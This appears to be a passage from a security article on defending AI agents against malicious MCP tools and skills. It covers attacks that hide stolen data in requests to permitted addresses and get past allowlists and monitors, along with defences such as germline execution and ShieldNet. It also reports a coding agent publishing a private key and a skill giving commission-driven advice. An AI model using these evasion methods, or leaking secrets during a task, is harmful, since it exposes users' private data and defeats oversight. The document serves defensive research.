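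Suppose an agent has a document tool that summarises files on the user's computer and reads scanned invoices using an outside text-recognition service. The company labels invoices "finance" and salary sheets "hr", and lets the service receive only finance documents. The agent has the tool summarise a salary sheet and, later, read an invoice. A hidden routine in the tool has kept the salary sheet in memory and adds it to the invoice request. The firewall lets the request through because the service's address is on its list, and the tool returns the right text.

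Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built and tested this attack in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. They also signed the malicious tool, and its signature was valid, because a signature proves who published a release, not what the release does.

The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that limits which files and addresses a tool may use. MCPGuard's network controls blocked every attempt to send data to an unlisted address, but the version of the tool that hid the data in an invoice request leaked it in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. MCPGuard worked as designed, because Meta built it to control where a tool connects, not what each request contains.

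Aun and colleagues then had a language model write more malicious versions of a note-reading tool. They kept 91 that worked normally and leaked planted data when nothing stopped them. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's address and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The list therefore stopped 78% of the tools, but the researchers chose how many of each kind to generate, so the figure doesn't predict how many real attacks such a list would stop. Attackers would also have more reason to use permitted addresses if most companies had these lists.

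### Separate copies for separate destinations

The researchers' own defence, germline execution, makes no attempt to find the hidden routine. It controls what data the routine can see:

1. The agent program loads the tool into a clean process that never receives user data.
2. For each call, a trusted program called a broker works out which documents each destination may see, using the company's labels.
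3. The broker makes a disposable copy of the clean process for each group of destinations with the same access. Each copy receives only the documents that its group may see, and the names of the others with nothing in them.
4. The broker sends a request to a destination only if it comes from that destination's copy.
5. It deletes the copies after the call. Anything the tool needs to remember goes into separate stores, which keep data for differently cleared destinations apart.

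In the afternoon call, the copy that contacts the text-recognition service has the invoice but never received the salary sheet, so the hidden routine runs and finds nothing to steal. The design also works if the agent gives the tool both documents in one call. One copy gets only the invoice and contacts the service. A second copy gets both documents and returns the result to the agent, and the broker never delivers that copy's requests to the service.

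The main test used 51 attack cases, each run three times under six defences:

| Defence | Runs that leaked, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on the tool's outputs | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy for all destinations | 9 (5.9%) |
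| Full germline execution | 0 |

The 5.9% comes from a reduced version of the researchers' own design. They also wrote the attacks, so the zero is weaker evidence than their proof that no destination can receive data it isn't cleared for, whatever the tool's code does.

The proof assumes that the copies can communicate only through the broker, that the clean process contains no user data, and that the operating system, the broker and the company's labels are correct. It also treats the text of a call as public, so the design doesn't protect a salary if the agent types it into a search query instead of passing it as a labelled document. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports the same gap in a different defence, which grants permission for each call but can't inspect sensitive content in an ordinary argument to an authorised destination.

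Germline execution adds little computing time. A call that needs one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and each further copy added about 56 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers gave the same output as before in 780 calls, except for clock times. Labelling the company's documents and deciding which destinations may receive each kind takes more work.

The design also does not cover some attacks. A tool could leak secrets through the timing of its requests, or send a harmful command that contains no private data, such as an instruction to delete a file. The broker also cannot copy a remote server, so it must treat every reply as if it may contain anything the server was ever cleared to receive. In one test, this stopped a harmless remote tool from making any of its three public posts, whereas ordinary labels blocked only one.

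### Watching a tool's network traffic

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to recognise an attack from the traffic it produces. A proxy on the user's machine decrypts web traffic, and the system turns each tool call's network activity into a list of events, such as address lookups and requests. A small language model, trained on examples of normal and malicious activity, then labels the list as harmless or as a particular kind of attack.

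To test the model, the researchers inserted 29 kinds of attack into tools from 139 real MCP servers without changing the tools' descriptions or outputs. In one example, a tool that tells the time also copied the settings of a network device. They trained the model on 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109. It scored 0.995 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless runs. It flagged 2.2% of harmless tools at least once, compared with 28.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.5% for Claude Opus 5 given the same traffic.

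About 95% of the test cases were malicious, a much higher share than a company would encounter. If 20 of 1,000 tools were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 20 correct alerts and 22 false ones. That is still manageable, and much better than most skill scanners. With monitoring, a normal exchange with the agent took about 21% longer.

ShieldNet detects attacks but doesn't block them. In live use with its default settings, it raised the alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after an attack ended. Checking smaller groups of events cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised false alarms to 16.5% of harmless runs. The system can't detect damage that stays on the user's machine or theft that happens on a remote server. Yuan and colleagues also left delayed attacks to future work, and a patient attacker would probably choose one.

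### Confinement needs lists too

People who favour strict admission reply that confinement still requires an allowlist, because somebody has to specify which files, addresses and functions each tool may use.

Microsoft's *Supplemental* guide to MCP policies gives examples of such a list. A proxy between the agent and the server checks each call against rules in order and applies the first that matches. One example blocks shell commands, allows file reading only in a documents folder, blocks database queries that delete things, and blocks every function it doesn't list. Of Microsoft's four ready-made policies, "standard" blocks obviously dangerous functions and allows most others, as a blocklist would, while "strict" works as an allowlist. Microsoft also offers a gate that requires a minimum trust score, although the score is for the agent making the call, not the tool. So even after a tool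 is admitted, the choice between the three methods has to be made again for each of its functions.

The proxy checks only the call. If it allows a file-reading function to run, hidden code in that function can do anything the server's process can do, so a company also needs the operating system to limit that process.

It is also hard to write one set of limits for every task. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe an agent that copies a configuration file into a new project and later publishes the project on GitHub. Each step is reasonable, but the file contains a private key. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Cutting off the network would prevent the leak, but they expect users to turn off such a broad limit quickly. They propose setting limits separately for each call, but their design assumes that somebody has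 already written the policy. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* also found that strict permissions could block legitimate variations in a call.

Software can write some of the rules for confining a tool. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a program that looks for risky abilities in a server's code and suggests matching container and file settings. But if a calendar connector contains code that runs commands, somebody still has to ask why a calendar needs it, just as a reviewer would before approving the tool.

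### Bad advice through permitted channels

Some malicious tools can do harm using only the access they are allowed. Suppose a coding agent uses an approved tool to check new code for security holes, and the tool reports that a dangerous change is safe. The tool has read only the code it was meant to read, and its report goes only to the agent. Limits on files and networks can't stop this, and neither can germline execution, which protects only against leaks. Unit 42 found a real example of dishonest advice in a skill that sent people with financial questions to links that earned commissions.

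Skills are also harder to confine than servers. If a skill is only text, there is no separate process to put in a container, and the agent follows the instructions with its own access. A company can limit that access, but a coding agent may need permission to change files, run programs and download packages for its ordinary work, and a skill can misuse any of those permissions.

### One policy for a company's coding agents

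A company can combine confinement with all three methods of admission. Suppose its developers request 1,000 tools for their coding agents, and 20 of the tools are malicious. The company could handle them as follows:

1. **Blocklist.** Software refuses any tool that is already on a public list of malware.
2. **Reputation.** The remaining requests go into a queue, with tools from publishers with long, clean records first. At half an hour each, reviewing about 1,000 tools would take one person more than 12 weeks, so the order makes a large difference to how long people wait. A forged reputation gets a tool reviewed sooner, but it doesn't get the tool approved.
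3. **Closed list.** A reviewer examines each tool and approves only the functions that the developers need. Agents can't load anything else.
4. **Pinning.** Each approval covers an exact version and its dependencies. The company waits a week before considering ordinary updates, and somebody reads the changes.
5. **Confinement.** Each tool can reach only the project folder and the addresses it needs, and never the developers' passwords or publishing keys.
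6. **Recall.** The software checks approved tools against the blocklist every time they start, and disables any that match.

The table follows the tools through a year. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Step | Assumed effect | Malicious tools left | Harmless tools left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | | 20 | 980 |
| Blocklist | Catches 40% of malicious tools | 12 | 980 |
| Review | Catches 75% of malicious tools and refuses 5% of harmless ones | 3 | 931 |
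| Updates | Ten harmless tools get a malicious release, and pinning keeps out nine | 4 | 930 |
| Confinement | Stops 75% of attacks | 1 | 930 |

In the end, one tool can still do harm. If the blocklist adds it after 30 days, recall stops it at that point. The company has also refused 49 harmless tools. If confinement breaks 2% of the other harmless tools, somebody has to correct the limits for about 19 of them.

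With no defences, 30 tools could have done harm, including 20 that were malicious when requested and ten that received malicious updates. Confinement alone would have left 7.5 of them on average, and the admission steps alone four. At these rates, confinement makes admission less important but doesn't replace it.

### When defences miss the same tools

The table multiplies the miss rates, which assumes that the defences fail independently. That is probably too optimistic, because an attack that is hard for one defence to stop is often hard for the next one too.

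Suppose 15 of the 20 malicious requests are for crude copies of old attacks that send data to the attacker's own server. The other five are for tools made by careful attackers, which have new names, hide the malicious routine in working code and send data through a permitted service. The blocklist catches eight of the crude tools. Review and confinement each catch all 15 crude tools and none of the careful ones. The three defences still catch 40%, 75% and 75% of the malicious requests, as before. But all five careful tools get through, whereas multiplying the miss rates predicts an average of 0.75.

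If the one malicious update that gets past pinning also gets past confinement, six tools can do harm instead of one. Admission alone would have left the same six, so confinement would have added nothing. If confinement instead stopped every tool that the earlier steps missed, none could do harm. The separate rates are consistent with any result from zero to six.

Some evidence suggests that defences do fail together. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 malicious releases, and a code scan flagged only one after they had disguised the code. Trial runs with three calls flagged 28 but missed releases that hid stolen data in permitted requests. Those releases also got past limits on where requests could go. Yuan and colleagues tried three scanners that read tools' descriptions, and none caught more than about 2% of the altered tools. Scanners often disagree about ordinary skills, but these three failed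 together because the attacks left the descriptions unchanged, so adding a second or third scanner of this kind would have helped very little.

A company should therefore choose defences that rely on different evidence. Germline execution complements code review because a routine hidden well enough to pass review still doesn't gain access to more data. Both defences can also fail because of one person's mistake. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a tool needs to read the whole mailbox may approve the tool and then write that access into its limits. If a colleague writes the limits instead, one mistake is less likely to defeat both defences.

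### Testing admission and confinement together

To find out how much admission still matters, researchers would need to run the same malicious tools through every defence and publish the combined results. They could use tools from real incidents and new ones from attackers who know a company's rules. They could run these in a copy of the company's systems that holds only fake data, and record whether the blocklist, the review and the confinement would each have stopped each tool. The most useful number would be the share of tools that get past both review and confinement.

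The tests should use limits that companies have written, because perfect policies may be rare. A survey could count how many admitted tools can read the user's whole home folder or contact any address, and how often employees turn the limits off. Researchers should test dishonest advice separately, by giving some agents an honest tool and others a biased copy, then comparing the agents' decisions.

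The earlier formula can be used to judge whether the results are good enough to skip review. In the example, 12 of the 992 tools left after the blocklist are malicious, so the user with $50,000 to lose could skip review only if confinement prevented about 92% of her expected loss from a malicious tool. If only 0.16% of the tools were malicious, as Liu and colleagues found in two skill registries, preventing about 38% would be enough, even without a blocklist.
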